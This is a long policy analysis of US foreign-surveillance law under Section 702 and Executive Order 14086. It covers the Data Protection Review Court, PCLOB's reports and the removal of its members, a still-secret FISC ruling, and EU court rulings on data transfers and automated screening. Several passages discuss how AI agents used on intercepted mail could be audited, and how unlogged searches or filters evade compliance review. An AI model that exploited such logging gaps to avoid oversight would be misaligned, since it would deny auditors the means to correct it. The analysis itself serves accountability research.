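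Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion said the plaintiffs' fear rested on a series of guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, choose Section 702 over other powers, get the FISC's approval, succeed in intercepting the messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. He also held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they only fear. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the interception was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts. Snowden's leaks, which began just over three months later, made Breyer's view look stronger.

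Even with better evidence, a case can fail if the government claims that a trial would expose state secrets. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had enough evidence that the NSA was copying some of its traffic for its case to continue. The court still dismissed the case to protect state secrets. Lena has no such evidence and, under the rulings on foreigners abroad, no Fourth Amendment rights. The DPRC's final notice is formally a "final agency action", which people can normally challenge in federal court, but a challenge would face the same obstacles.

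Americans have no equivalent of the DPRC. The chemist in Houston who writes to Ana can complain to an inspector general or to ODNI, but no panel has to review the answer and order a remedy. Lena can get a classified investigation by filing a complaint based only on suspicion, while the American plaintiffs in *Clapper*, who also suspected surveillance, were denied standing. The chemist still has constitutional rights and special limits on searches for his name, and if he did establish standing, a judge could explain the ruling publicly and order changes to a whole program. It would be fair to offer Americans a process like the DPRC's.

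The Judicial Redress Act, which became law in 2016, gives citizens of designated countries some of the rights that Americans have under the Privacy Act of 1974. The Privacy Act lets Americans see and correct many of the records that federal agencies hold on them, and sue over some kinds of misuse. Citizens of designated countries can sue if a designated agency wrongly refuses to show or correct a record about them, or if an agency deliberately discloses one unlawfully.

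The Judicial Redress Act would not help Lena, who lives in Austria but is a citizen of Serbia, which is not a designated country. It would not help an Austrian colleague either, because it covers records that an authority or company in a designated country transferred to a US agency for law enforcement, not emails that the NSA intercepted itself. Agencies can also exempt classified records from the Privacy Act's rights of access. The Privacy Act has gaps even for Americans, and Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that it urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

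### Whether complaints can keep up with the software

The process depends on people suspecting something. Lena did because she lost a visa. Most people whom a model wrongly flags will notice nothing.

In the earlier example, screening 100 million people wrongly flagged about 95,000 foreigners abroad. If they were spread around the world in proportion to population, about 6,000 would live in qualifying states. Suppose one in a hundred of those suffered a consequence they could see, such as a refused visa, and one in ten of those complained. The officer would receive about six complaints. Even if all six succeeded, they would not require the agency to correct the records of the other wrongly flagged people.

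If the officer found the same translation error in four of those six cases, the agency would have good reason to suspect the model and recheck everyone the model had flagged. Complaints work better as a sample for finding faults than as a way to repair the harm, but only if somebody looks for patterns across cases. The order asks the officer and the judges to decide individual complaints but doesn't require them to look for a common cause.

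A surge of complaints would create the opposite problem. In 2015 the British surveillance tribunal ruled that GCHQ had acted unlawfully in receiving data from the NSA. The campaign group Privacy International then helped more than 600 people ask the tribunal whether GCHQ had spied on them. Two of them, Joshua Wieder and Claudio Guarnieri, later took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. A similar campaign in the EU would be easy to organize, since complainants need no proof and a language model could help them fill in the form.

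If one person in 100,000 in the qualifying states complained each year, the officer would receive about 5,300 complaints. If a tenth of those people went on to the Data Protection Review Court, six judges sitting in threes would hear about 265 cases each, roughly one every working day. The Attorney General could appoint more judges, and the court has planned for large numbers of similar applications, which its chief judge can ask the full court to discuss. Software could find the relevant records faster, but a model that did most of the officer's searching would need checking too.

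### When the harm comes from a model

The order requires agencies to keep records, partly to support the complaints process. These records cover why an agency collected Ana's messages, but not what a model later did with the email from Lena that was collected with them.

| Source of the harm | What the officer could examine | What further records the officer would need |
|---|---|---|
| A report in which a model infers that Lena diverts chemicals | The report and the messages it cites | The question, the model's version, every message it opened, and its draft before an analyst edited it |
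| A risk score next to her name | The number, if an agency kept it | The data behind it, the threshold for action, error rates for people like her, and who received the score |
| A search that nobody logged | Perhaps only her stored email | A log of the messages the model read, including those it did not report |

**Inferences** are the easiest of these to review. Under the order, agencies may put personal information in intelligence products only if they follow the intelligence agencies' standards for accuracy and objectivity, which include considering other interpretations of the data. If a model interpreted Lena's solvent order as a drug purchase and no analyst asked whether a laboratory might need it, the officer could find a violation. But the rule covers only intelligence products, so an agency could argue that it doesn't apply to a conclusion that stays in a database, even if a visa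 official can look it up there.

Risk scores are harder to judge, because Lena must show that an agency broke a rule, and the order doesn't specify how accurate a score must be. A score may therefore be wrong about her without breaking any rule. Her advocate could argue that the scoring was disproportionate, if that test applies to analysis at all. The agency might answer that the officer must defer to its judgment, but the order calls for deference to determinations "made by national security officials", and a model is not an official. The agency would have to show that a person had considered the score and adopted it, and approving a list of thousands of scores should not count.

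**An unlogged search** may leave the officer nothing to find. Suppose a model reads Lena's email while answering a question about a laboratory in Mexico and adds her to a list. A visa official sees the list, and the agency later deletes both the list and the email. The harm to Lena would remain, but the officer would find no trace of her, and the judges would have to decide that there was no evidence of surveillance, just as they would if no agency had ever handled her messages.

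Even with a complete log, the officer might not find what a model concluded about her. The officer will search for the name and address on her complaint, but if the model had connected her to an anonymous forum account by her writing style, its notes might be filed under the forum name. The log would need to link each conclusion to every identity the model had assigned to her.

That creates its own privacy problem, because an index of everyone a model has read about, with all their accounts, would be a very useful surveillance tool. An agency could reduce the danger by keeping the index separately, letting only the civil liberties officer search it, and deleting each entry once the time for a complaint had passed. The audit records that ODNI's AI directive requires would help Lena only if they covered messages that the model read but did not cite, and if agencies kept them long enough for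 her to lose a visa, suspect why and file a complaint.

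## Who checks the agencies

Most foreigners will never file a complaint, so they depend on bodies that check the agencies without waiting for one. Several oversee surveillance under Section 702, but collection under Executive Order 12333 has fewer checks because no court is involved and no public rule requires the Justice Department to review each choice of target.

| Overseer | What it sees of foreigners' data under Section 702 | What it can do | Can the President dismiss its members? |
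|---|---|---|---|
| FISC | The agencies' procedures, reports of violations, and any samples it asks for | Refuse approval or order changes | No |
| Justice Department and ODNI | A record of every targeting decision; samples of the FBI's searches | Correct the agencies and report violations to the court | Yes |
| Inspectors general | Agency records on whatever subject they audit | Recommend changes | Yes |
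| Congress | Classified reports and briefings | Change the law or the budget | No |
| PCLOB | Classified procedures, statistics and briefings | Recommend changes | The government says yes |

### What each overseer looks for

The FISC can restrict the program. In 2022 it ruled that the government could not compel one company to hand over messages, because the company did not fit FISA's definition of a provider, and the FISC's appeals court agreed. Congress widened the definition in 2024. PCLOB's staff-written *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) records the Justice Department's assurance that it uses the wider definition only for the kind of service the court had excluded.

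But the law focuses the court's review mainly on Americans. The judges decide whether the targeting procedures are "reasonably designed" to keep the agencies from targeting people in the United States or deliberately collecting purely domestic messages. They also apply the Fourth Amendment, which, according to the appeals courts, does not protect Ana. Neither test requires the judges to consider whether her mail was worth collecting.

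Since 2024 the court has had to appoint at least one independent adviser, known as an amicus curiae, for each yearly certification unless it finds a reason not to. In 2025 the advisers warned that checking foreign travelers against the new drug data would expose more information about Americans. In response, the government narrowed what the NSA could pass on about those Americans, but the change did not benefit the travelers.

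The Justice Department sees more of the individual decisions, including the one to target Ana. It and ODNI also assess the agencies' compliance every six months, but the results take a long time to become public. ODNI (2025) released the assessment for June to November 2022 in July 2025. The two offices are checking a program that their own heads certify to the court.

Searches about foreigners get less scrutiny than searches about Americans. The Justice Department must audit every FBI search that uses a US-person term, and the FBI's seven internal auditors check the same searches every week. Both check only a sample of the searches about foreigners.

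Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI no longer seemed to be making widespread improper searches for Americans. According to CQ-Roll Call (2025), the office had studied only one year and would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". Inspectors general have also become less secure in their posts, because President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

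Congress can change any of these rules, but it depends on the executive branch for information. The 2024 law let certain members attend FISC proceedings. The Justice Department then barred them from taking notes and limited what they could discuss with colleagues. Senators from both parties objected. Members also tend to ask more about the people who elect them than about foreigners. The same law requires the FBI to notify congressional leaders when it searches for information about a member of Congress.

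### A court ruling that is still secret

When the FISC renewed its approval of Section 702 on 17 March 2026, the judge raised concerns about tools that the FBI, NSA and other agencies use to filter the raw data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires, according to a WIRED report relayed by VPNLab.io (2026).

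From 2014, an FBI system let analysts run a search, then choose a person from a drop-down list and see only that person's messages. Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter during a visit to a field office in August 2024. Six months later they decided that each use of the filter was a new search, and the FBI switched it off until each use could be recorded. The Brennan Center, citing newspaper reports, says the 2026 ruling found that the FBI was using another such tool and that the NSA and CIA were using similar ones.

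If, as the Justice Department decided, choosing Jonas from a list of Ana's correspondents is a new search, then an AI agent's move from her messages to his is presumably one too, and each step needs its own factual basis. An agency could still argue that its agent works differently, because the decision depended partly on how the FBI's system was built. The filter ran for ten years before anyone objected, because auditors examine logged searches and the system did not log uses of the filter as searches.

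Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, asked the administration to publish the March ruling by 15 May, but it did not. In June Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the ruling described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and referred them to a classified letter for the details. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the government's 180-day deadline for reviewing such rulings for release passed on 13 September. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that the continued secrecy is illegal. EPIC has sued ODNI to get the ruling.

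On 4 December the government still had not published the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's (FISC) latest ruling on Section 702. Delays of several months are normal for FISC rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service, but because of this one, Congress may vote on renewing Section 702 before the public can read the court's findings.

### PCLOB's three reports on Section 702

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five seats, and no more than three of its members may belong to the same party. Members and staff with security clearances can read classified records, but the board can only recommend changes. Congress created it to review counterterrorism measures, so surveillance for other purposes is at the edge of its remit. It has published three reports on Section 702, in July 2014, September 2023 and April 2026.

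The 2014 report found the core of the Section 702 program lawful and valuable. It reassured readers that the program would be a poor tool for suppressing American dissent because it "disallows comprehensive monitoring of any U.S. person." The 2026 report repeats this passage. That limit does not protect foreigners such as a Brazilian opposition politician, whose entire mailbox the NSA may collect.

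The board put off the question of what the program owed foreigners until its review of President Obama's 2014 directive, which covered all signals intelligence. Two of its recommendations nevertheless helped foreigners. It wanted NSA analysts to write down why they expected a target to yield foreign intelligence, which the agency now requires. It also wanted the government to give the FISC a random sample of targeting decisions, so that a judge would see at least some individual cases. The members' separate statements mainly concerned Americans, particularly whether a court should approve searches for them.

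The 2023 report covered foreigners in more depth. The majority listed among the program's risks that targets need not be suspected of wrongdoing and that no judge considers them individually. It recommended that Congress write the twelve permitted purposes of Executive Order 14086 into law. It also recommended that Congress legally require the random sample of targeting decisions, according to Roll Call's *Privacy board recommends changes to Section 702 surveillance authority* (2023).

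In 2024, Congress expanded the Section 702 surveillance program to cover the drug trade and wrote its use for vetting foreign travelers into law. It did not enact the twelve purposes for which Executive Order 14086 allows signals intelligence collection, so a President could still abandon them by revoking the order.

The board adopted the 2023 report by three votes to two. The majority wanted the FISC to approve searches for Americans. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, went further in a separate statement and supported a warrant requirement, CyberScoop reported. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, dissented and opposed court approval. The members disagreed mostly about Americans, but readers could at least compare the conclusions both sides drew from the same classified evidence.

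The staff produced the 2026 report when Williams was the only member. It covers changes since 2023 and includes no separate statements. It describes Executive Order 14086 in one paragraph, and most of its findings concern searches for Americans.

Some of its findings do concern foreigners. The 2024 law largely stopped the FBI from searching Section 702 data solely to find evidence of crime. The law doesn't make clear whether this ban covers searches for foreigners, but the FBI and the Justice Department apply it to everyone. The law also permanently banned "abouts" collection, in which the NSA gathered messages that merely mentioned a target's address. If Ana is a target and Jonas emails her address to a colleague, the NSA may no longer collect his message just because it contains her address.

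The staff worried that the government was vetting travelers too little. Only the NSA may search Section 702 data for this purpose, and it does so at the request of a government vetting center. The NSA looked only for links to terrorism until 2024, when it added drug trafficking. It told the staff that the change had been "monumental" in helping it spot applicants' possible links to traffickers. The staff questioned whether the process fulfills Congress's aims, but their report doesn't examine how often the NSA flags the wrong traveler.

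The public version of the 2026 report does not mention artificial intelligence, although Anthropic's chief executive had written five weeks earlier that national security agencies were using Claude. It covers only older kinds of automation, such as the FBI's "batch jobs", which run many searches on a single justification. The White House, the agencies and Congress received a classified version, which may discuss AI.

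Batch jobs are the closest existing model for regulating AI agents. Between 2019 and 2021 they produced tens of thousands of improper searches, because one bad decision affected every search in a batch. Since September 2023 an FBI lawyer has had to approve each batch in advance, and every search in it must meet the standard on its own. Very few improper searches have come from batches since then. But the FBI ran only 3,486 searches this way in 2025, and a lawyer could not review millions.

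### What the compliance figure measures

In every half-year from June 2021 to November 2024, the targeting compliance rate was at least 99.82 percent for the NSA and at least 99.96 percent for the FBI. The staff report concludes that the agencies overwhelmingly do not target foreigners without a valid intelligence purpose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, which supports the program, says that compliance "continues to flirt with perfection".

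A footnote defines the rate. The Justice Department and ODNI count the incidents in which an agency broke its targeting procedures during a period, then divide by the average number of selectors under collection in that period:

compliance rate = 1 − (incidents ÷ average number of selectors)

An incident might be choosing a selector improperly, failing to stop collection in time when a target enters the United States, gathering too much, or making a paperwork error. If each of the 349,823 targets in 2025 had one selector, an incident rate of 0.18 percent would mean about 630 incidents in six months.

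The figure is a valuable measure of how well the agencies follow their rules, but it doesn't show how many targets turned out to be useful or how many people like Jonas the collection swept in. If an analyst reasonably expects Ana's account to reveal traffickers and it contains only invoices, nobody has broken a rule and the figure stays the same.

The rate may also look better than a rate per decision would, because the denominator includes selectors that analysts chose years earlier. If a quarter of the selectors were new in a given half-year and nearly all the incidents involved those, the error rate for new decisions would be about 0.7 percent. The real share of new selectors is unknown, and some incidents, such as failing to stop collection in time, can involve old ones.

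The numerator includes only incidents that somebody found. The figures also come from the agencies that the public is supposed to use them to judge, as The American Prospect (2026) says of the FBI's improved search record. Justice Department lawyers review every targeting decision, so they probably miss fewer errors there than in searches. But they review what the analyst wrote, and may accept an explanation that is plausible but mistaken.

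### More decisions than people can review

Suppose the error rate stays at 0.2 percent, a reviewer spends ten minutes on each decision, and each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year.

| Decisions a year | Errors at 0.2 percent | Reviewers needed to check every decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | About 9 |
| 350,000 | 700 | About 32 |
| 10 million | 20,000 | About 930 |

The agency could truthfully report 99.8 percent compliance in every row, but the last row has a hundred times as many mistakes as the first. Targeting is unlikely to grow that fast while analysts must choose each target. Searches and decisions about which messages to keep could, because a model can do both.

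The FBI's seven auditors can keep up because they have few searches to check. The FBI used 7,413 US-person search terms in 2025, about 20 a week for each auditor. If an AI agent ran 200 searches to answer each question, 37 questions would produce about as many searches as the auditors now check in a year.

Paperwork also limits how many searches people make. The number of US-person search terms the FBI used fell by 87 percent between 2023 and 2025, and the Justice Department suggested that long forms, frequent audits and fear of discipline might be discouraging staff. The PCLOB staff reasonably worry that investigators are missing threats as a result. But a model that fills in the forms would remove the discouragement whether or not a search was justified, and even now the FBI does not require a written justification for each search on a foreigner.

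Random samples can solve part of the problem. If reviewers check 10,000 decisions chosen at random from 10 million, they should find about 20 errors and can estimate that the true error rate is roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The checking takes one person about a year, and a sample of this size gives nearly as precise an estimate for 10 million decisions as for 100,000. But sampling leaves the other 19,980 errors uncorrected, including any that led an official to refuse Jonas entry to Florida.

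Automated review could find many of the errors. Suppose a second model checks all 10 million decisions, catches 90 percent of the 20,000 errors and wrongly flags 1 percent of the proper decisions. It would flag 117,800 decisions, 18,000 of them errors. About eleven people could check the flagged decisions, compared with 930 to check all 10 million. The model would still miss 2,000 errors, but checking every decision by hand would be unaffordable and would miss some too.

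These calculations assume that errors are scattered and that the rate stays constant, which is optimistic for a model. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29 percent of the FBI searches that reviewers sampled broke the rules. Most of those errors came from one analyst who had misunderstood the rules, and without that analyst the rate would have been 1.61 percent. A model that misapplied a rule would repeat the mistake in every case it handled. But engineers could correct the model once, whereas the FBI has to retrain its staff every year.

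The agencies are not yet ready for automated review. Congress required ODNI to study whether the FBI could monitor compliance in its Section 702 systems in nearly real time, and ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the bureau lacked the resources to do so within a year. The PCLOB staff also wanted Congress to fund an overhaul of the systems. An automated reviewer, like a human one, could not see what a tool had done if the tool left no record, as happened with the FBI's filter.

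### The removals from PCLOB

In January 2025 the White House asked the board's three Democrats to resign, then removed them without accusing them of wrongdoing. They were Travis LeBlanc, the computer scientist Edward Felten, and Franklin, whose term was about to end. One seat was already vacant, so Williams was the only member left on a board that needs three for a quorum.

LeBlanc and Felten sued. The law that created the modern board doesn't say whether the President may remove its members, but on 21 May 2025 the district court held that he needed cause to do so. Its *Memorandum Opinion* describes the board as an independent, nonpartisan body of experts. That summer a panel of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the decision while the government appealed. LeBlanc and Felten have been off the board since.

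The Justice Department's first argument is that the statute does not protect members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) from removal. It called it "particularly implausible" that Congress had given them that protection when it rewrote the law in 2007, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025). The members answer that fixed, staggered terms and a limit on each party's seats would mean little if a President could dismiss everyone from the other party.

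The appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. President Trump had fired her without cause, although the statute allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

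On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the President may remove the commission's members. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* describes the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The next day the Court declined to take the case of a former member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, leaving her removal in place.

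*Slaughter* makes the PCLOB members' case much harder but may not decide it, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies and make rules, whereas PCLOB can only investigate and advise. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit suggested that removal limits might survive for "only agencies with purely advisory functions", as the National Law Review reported. It is uncertain whether that exception still exists after *Slaughter*.

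A more recent ruling may help the members. On 10 November 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel held in *Abramowitz v. Lake* (Pillard, 2026) that officials could not fire the director of Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, without a separate board's approval, and that this limit was consistent with the President's constitutional powers. But Congress had written that limit into the statute. LeBlanc and Felten must first persuade the judges that Congress meant to protect them without saying so.

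The appeals court heard their case in November. James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the outcome could affect how other agencies work. No ruling had appeared by early December.

### The case for presidential control

The government argues that Article II gives the executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. Otherwise unelected officials could block policies that voters chose, and voters would not know whom to blame. If surveillance goes too far, voters can vote against the President or the President's party. Defenders of this view can add that the FISC and Congress, which the President does not control, still oversee Section 702.

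This is a serious argument about how Americans should govern themselves, but it applies much less to Ana, who cannot vote in American elections. The reply about other overseers is also weak for collection under Executive Order 12333, which no court reviews. PCLOB was one of the few bodies outside the intelligence agencies that could examine that collection. The board reviewed XKEYSCORE but kept the report classified, and in 2021 LeBlanc publicly criticized the review for not asking important questions. A member whom the President can dismiss at will would need more courage to make such a criticism.

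The practical argument is that the board's work continues. A spokesperson told Nextgov that the board was still producing "professional staff reports" under rules that a full quorum had adopted in October 2024. That quorum had also approved the Section 702 project before the removals. The staff obtained classified briefings, persuaded the agencies to declassify some information, and published unflattering details such as the FBI's 5.29 percent error rate. They also completed the 2025 review of the agencies' procedures under Executive Order 14086.

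Critics reply that a board with one member cannot provide the oversight Congress intended. In Nextgov, Laperruque, who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls the 2026 report "a BethCLOB report", and Wyden points out that Williams is "a former Trump appointee". These criticisms are not evidence that the staff got a fact wrong.

The March ruling is stronger evidence that something is missing. The staff published their report two weeks after the FISC reportedly criticized filtering tools at several agencies. The public version discusses only the FBI's older filter, which the staff consider fixed and of minimal risk to privacy, and describes the agencies' procedures as they stood in 2025. Secrecy may have prevented the staff from mentioning the new ruling. If the board had been full, a member who thought the public version was misleading could have said so in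 a separate statement, at least in general terms.

The staff can finish work that the old board approved, but a study of how the agencies use AI on intercepted messages would be a new project. According to Nextgov, the board needs three members to conduct oversight business, so such a study may have to wait until the President nominates and the Senate confirms new members.

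## What European courts require of US surveillance law

The European Union's courts have no authority over the NSA, but they can strike down the decisions that let companies send Europeans' personal data freely to the United States. They have done so twice because of American surveillance, and the second ruling led to Executive Order 14086.

EU law generally forbids companies to send personal data to countries that protect it poorly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can find that a country's protection is "adequate", and companies may then send data there without further permission. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, can annul such a finding. The CJEU, in Luxembourg, is separate from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which decided *Big Brother Watch*. The CJEU applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects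 private life and communications (Article 7), personal data (Article 8) and access to an independent tribunal (Article 47).

### From "adequate" to "essentially equivalent"

EU legislation did not define "adequate", so the CJEU did in *Schrems* (2015), often called *Schrems I*. A foreign country's domestic law or international commitments must in fact ensure protection "essentially equivalent", though not identical, to what the EU guarantees. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could escape the EU's rules by processing data abroad.

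A country may choose its own means, such as a special panel instead of the ordinary courts. But the means must work in practice, so the Commission has to examine both the rules and what officials do. It must also recheck its finding periodically, and whenever evidence casts doubt on it. Judges who review the finding should take later events into account and apply strict scrutiny, because a mistake could affect many people.

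The case began with Max Schrems, an Austrian who had used Facebook since 2008. Facebook's Irish subsidiary sent users' data to servers in the United States. In June 2013, within weeks of Snowden's first leaks, Schrems asked the Irish data protection commissioner to stop the transfers. The commissioner refused because he saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's data, and because the European Commission had found in 2000 that American companies protected data adequately if they signed up to the Safe Harbor principles. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had done so. The principles did not bind US agencies, and companies had to disregard them whenever they conflicted with national security requirements.

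On 6 October 2015 the CJEU struck down the Safe Harbor decision on a narrow ground. The Commission had made no finding about limits on American surveillance or remedies against it, so it had never established that the United States ensured adequate protection. But the judgment also described two kinds of law that violate the "essence" of a right, which no public purpose can justify: laws that give the authorities generalized access to the content of communications, and laws that give people no legal way to see, correct or delete data about themselves.

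### Why Privacy Shield fell

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. Schrems's complaint came before the CJEU again, and on 16 July 2020 the court struck down that approval too, in *Case C-311/18*, known as *Schrems II*. This time it examined the American rules, relying largely on the Commission's description of them.

EU law allows interference with privacy only as far as strictly necessary. The law that authorizes the interference must itself set clear and precise rules on its scope, along with minimum safeguards. The court held that Section 702 failed this test because the FISC approves programs without checking whether the agencies have properly targeted individuals, and because the statute sets no limits that protect non-US persons. Executive Order 12333 also failed, because it allowed the NSA to collect data in bulk as it traveled to the United States, without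 judicial review or clear limits on how much. President Obama's 2014 directive restrained the agencies, but the US government conceded that it gave people no rights they could enforce in court.

The finding on Section 702 was somewhat harsh, because analysts already had to justify each target. But most of the program's limits were in procedures that the government drafts itself, and none of them required anyone to consider whether reading a clerk's mail was worth the intrusion.

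The second fault was the lack of a court. Privacy Shield let Europeans complain to an ombudsperson, a senior State Department official appointed by and reporting to the Secretary of State. The ombudsperson had no protection from dismissal, and nothing showed that this official could bind the intelligence agencies. The court held that people must be able to go to an independent and impartial tribunal to see their data or have it corrected or deleted.

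The judgment also affected the many companies that send data abroad under standard contractual clauses (contract terms approved by the Commission) rather than Privacy Shield. The CJEU upheld the clauses but required each exporter to check whether the destination's surveillance law prevents them from protecting the data, and to stop sending data if it does. Limits on the NSA therefore matter even to European companies that take no part in any EU-US arrangement.

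### The ruling in *Latombe*

Executive Order 14086 was meant to fix both faults. It introduced tests of necessity and proportionality and replaced the ombudsperson with the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC). On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted the decision behind the Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, the court below the CJEU, to annul the decision. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

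Latombe argued that the DPRC depended on the executive. The Attorney General appoints its judges after consulting PCLOB, which is part of the executive branch. The General Court answered that PCLOB's membership had to be bipartisan (Nash 2025, *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*). It also relied on the rules against interfering with the judges or dismissing them without cause. Latombe also objected that an executive act rather than a law had created the DPRC. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the General Court thought this did not matter as long as the guarantees were equivalent in substance.

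The judges' answer about PCLOB was already out of date when they ruled, because the board by then had only one member. They considered only the situation in July 2023. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, criticizes this as a departure from the CJEU's rule that later events count. According to Nash, the court limited its review in this way because Latombe had asked it to annul the decision directly, and in such cases judges consider whether an act was lawful when the Commission adopted it. Either way, the ruling offers little reassurance about the board or the DPRC as they are now.

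**Bulk collection without prior approval.** Latombe objected that no judge or independent body approves bulk collection in advance. The General Court found that Section 702 allows only targeted collection. For bulk collection outside Section 702, it held that *Schrems II* requires judicial review only after collection, and that the DPRC provides it.

This seems the weakest of the three answers. The DPRC hears only individual complaints, which are a poor substitute for approval of a whole program because the people affected usually do not know it exists. The General Court also drew on *Big Brother Watch*, but in that case the Strasbourg judges required independent approval at the outset of bulk interception and faulted Britain for leaving that approval to a minister. Nash thinks the General Court read the earlier rulings narrowly and doubts that the CJEU would do the same.

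**Automated decisions.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if these have legal or similarly serious effects. Latombe complained that American law has no general equivalent. The General Court replied that the GDPR still binds many of the American companies that receive the data, and that US laws on lending, employment, housing and insurance cover most of the other important decisions. It considered the remaining cases too few to matter. According to Baker McKenzie, the Commission had looked for automated decisions by Privacy Shield companies in 2018 and 2019 and found no evidence of any.

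That answer concerns companies. The ruling is relevant if software at an American bank refuses Jonas a loan, but not if a model at the NSA labels him a trafficker's contact, because Latombe did not ask whether intelligence agencies may analyze people automatically.

### The appeal

Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

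1. The General Court was wrong to find that the rules for appointing and dismissing DPRC judges secure their independence.
2. It should have cared about the legal form of the text that created the DPRC, since the Charter requires a tribunal "previously established by law".
3. It misread the case law in holding that bulk collection needs no independent approval in advance, and wrongly dismissed the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net* rulings as irrelevant.
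4. It should have objected to the President's power to add secretly to the purposes of bulk collection. Latombe relies here on a 2015 Strasbourg judgment against Russia's secret interception of phone calls.

He did not appeal on automated decisions. Nash thinks the CJEU could also dismiss the appeal without considering his arguments, because the General Court did not decide whether the framework affected him closely enough to let him sue.

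In many cases an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the court, proposes an outcome before the judges decide. Duball reported on 19 November that Latombe was still waiting, and by early December 2026 neither an Advocate General's opinion nor a judgment had appeared in his appeal.

### Automated analysis inside the EU

The rulings that Latombe invokes matter for AI because the CJEU has considered three times what safeguards automated analysis needs. They rest on the principle that the need for safeguards is greater when software processes personal data. *Schrems II* applied that principle to the United States but did not need to work out its details.

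**Passenger records sent to Canada.** In Opinion 1/15 (July 2017), the CJEU blocked a draft agreement under which airlines would have given Canada their passengers' booking records for automated screening. The court noted that such screening has a significant margin of error. It required the screening criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and it required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities took any step against a passenger.

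*La Quadrature du Net*, decided in October 2020, is the case closest to signals intelligence. A French law let the intelligence services make phone and internet companies run software over all their customers' traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The CJEU held that this analysis interferes with privacy and data protection "regardless of how that data is used subsequently", even though the services learned nobody's identity until the software had found something. Richard Posner's view that sifting by machine cannot invade privacy is therefore wrong under EU law, at least for traffic and location data.

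The court allows a state to order such screening if it faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, and only for as long as strictly necessary. A court or an independent body whose decisions are binding must be able to review the order. The screening criteria must meet the same standard as those for Canada, and the authorities must retest them regularly. A person must check each match before anyone acts on it. If the authorities then identify someone and study that person's data more closely, they must tell that person once doing so no longer endangers their work.

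In *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), the CJEU upheld the EU's own law on screening air passenger records by interpreting it strictly. States may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. According to IEU Monitoring's summary of the ruling, they also may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. The judges explained that people may be unable to find out why such a system flagged a passenger, which would leave that passenger without an effective way to challenge the result.

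The judges had evidence of how much human review matters. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five in six of the passengers the software picked out were wrong matches. Without that review, the authorities could have questioned or turned away all of them.

The ban on self-learning systems does not clearly cover language models. Once an agency has installed one, its weights stay the same until engineers update it, so it does not change its own criteria in the sense the judges probably had in mind. But their reason for the ban applies fully, because no one can reliably explain why a model flagged Lena's solvent order. The EU law also requires officials to set the criteria in advance, and they have not done that if they only instruct the model to flag "anything suspicious."

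### How the executive order compares

| What the CJEU has required | What Executive Order 14086 provides |
|---|---|
| Clear and precise rules on when automated analysis may take place | No mention of automated analysis; lists of permitted purposes for collecting data and for searching bulk data |
| Screening of a whole population's traffic data only during a serious threat, for a limited time | Six purposes for using bulk data; no finding of a threat and no end date |
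| Binding review of the decision to screen, by a court or independent body | The agency decides; the civil liberties officer and the DPRC consider individual complaints |
| Specific, reliable and non-discriminatory criteria, which the authorities retest | A ban on collecting data in order to disadvantage people for their ethnicity, religion and similar traits; no test of a model's reliability |
| A human check of each match before anyone acts on it | No such rule; standards of accuracy for finished intelligence products |
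| No system that changes its own criteria without human control | No such rule |
| Notice to people whom the analysis has identified, once this is safe | Notice only to people who complained, and only if the agencies declassify something |

The order falls short in every row, though some of the differences are smaller than they look. Only *La Quadrature* concerned intelligence services, and it dealt with software that searched the records of everyone in the country. Section 702 data comes from chosen targets, so the CJEU might not require a national emergency before a model may search it. The rulings on passengers concerned police and border checks, where one wrong match can lead to an arrest at the gate. The court could accept a looser rule for a model that only selects emails for an analyst to read.

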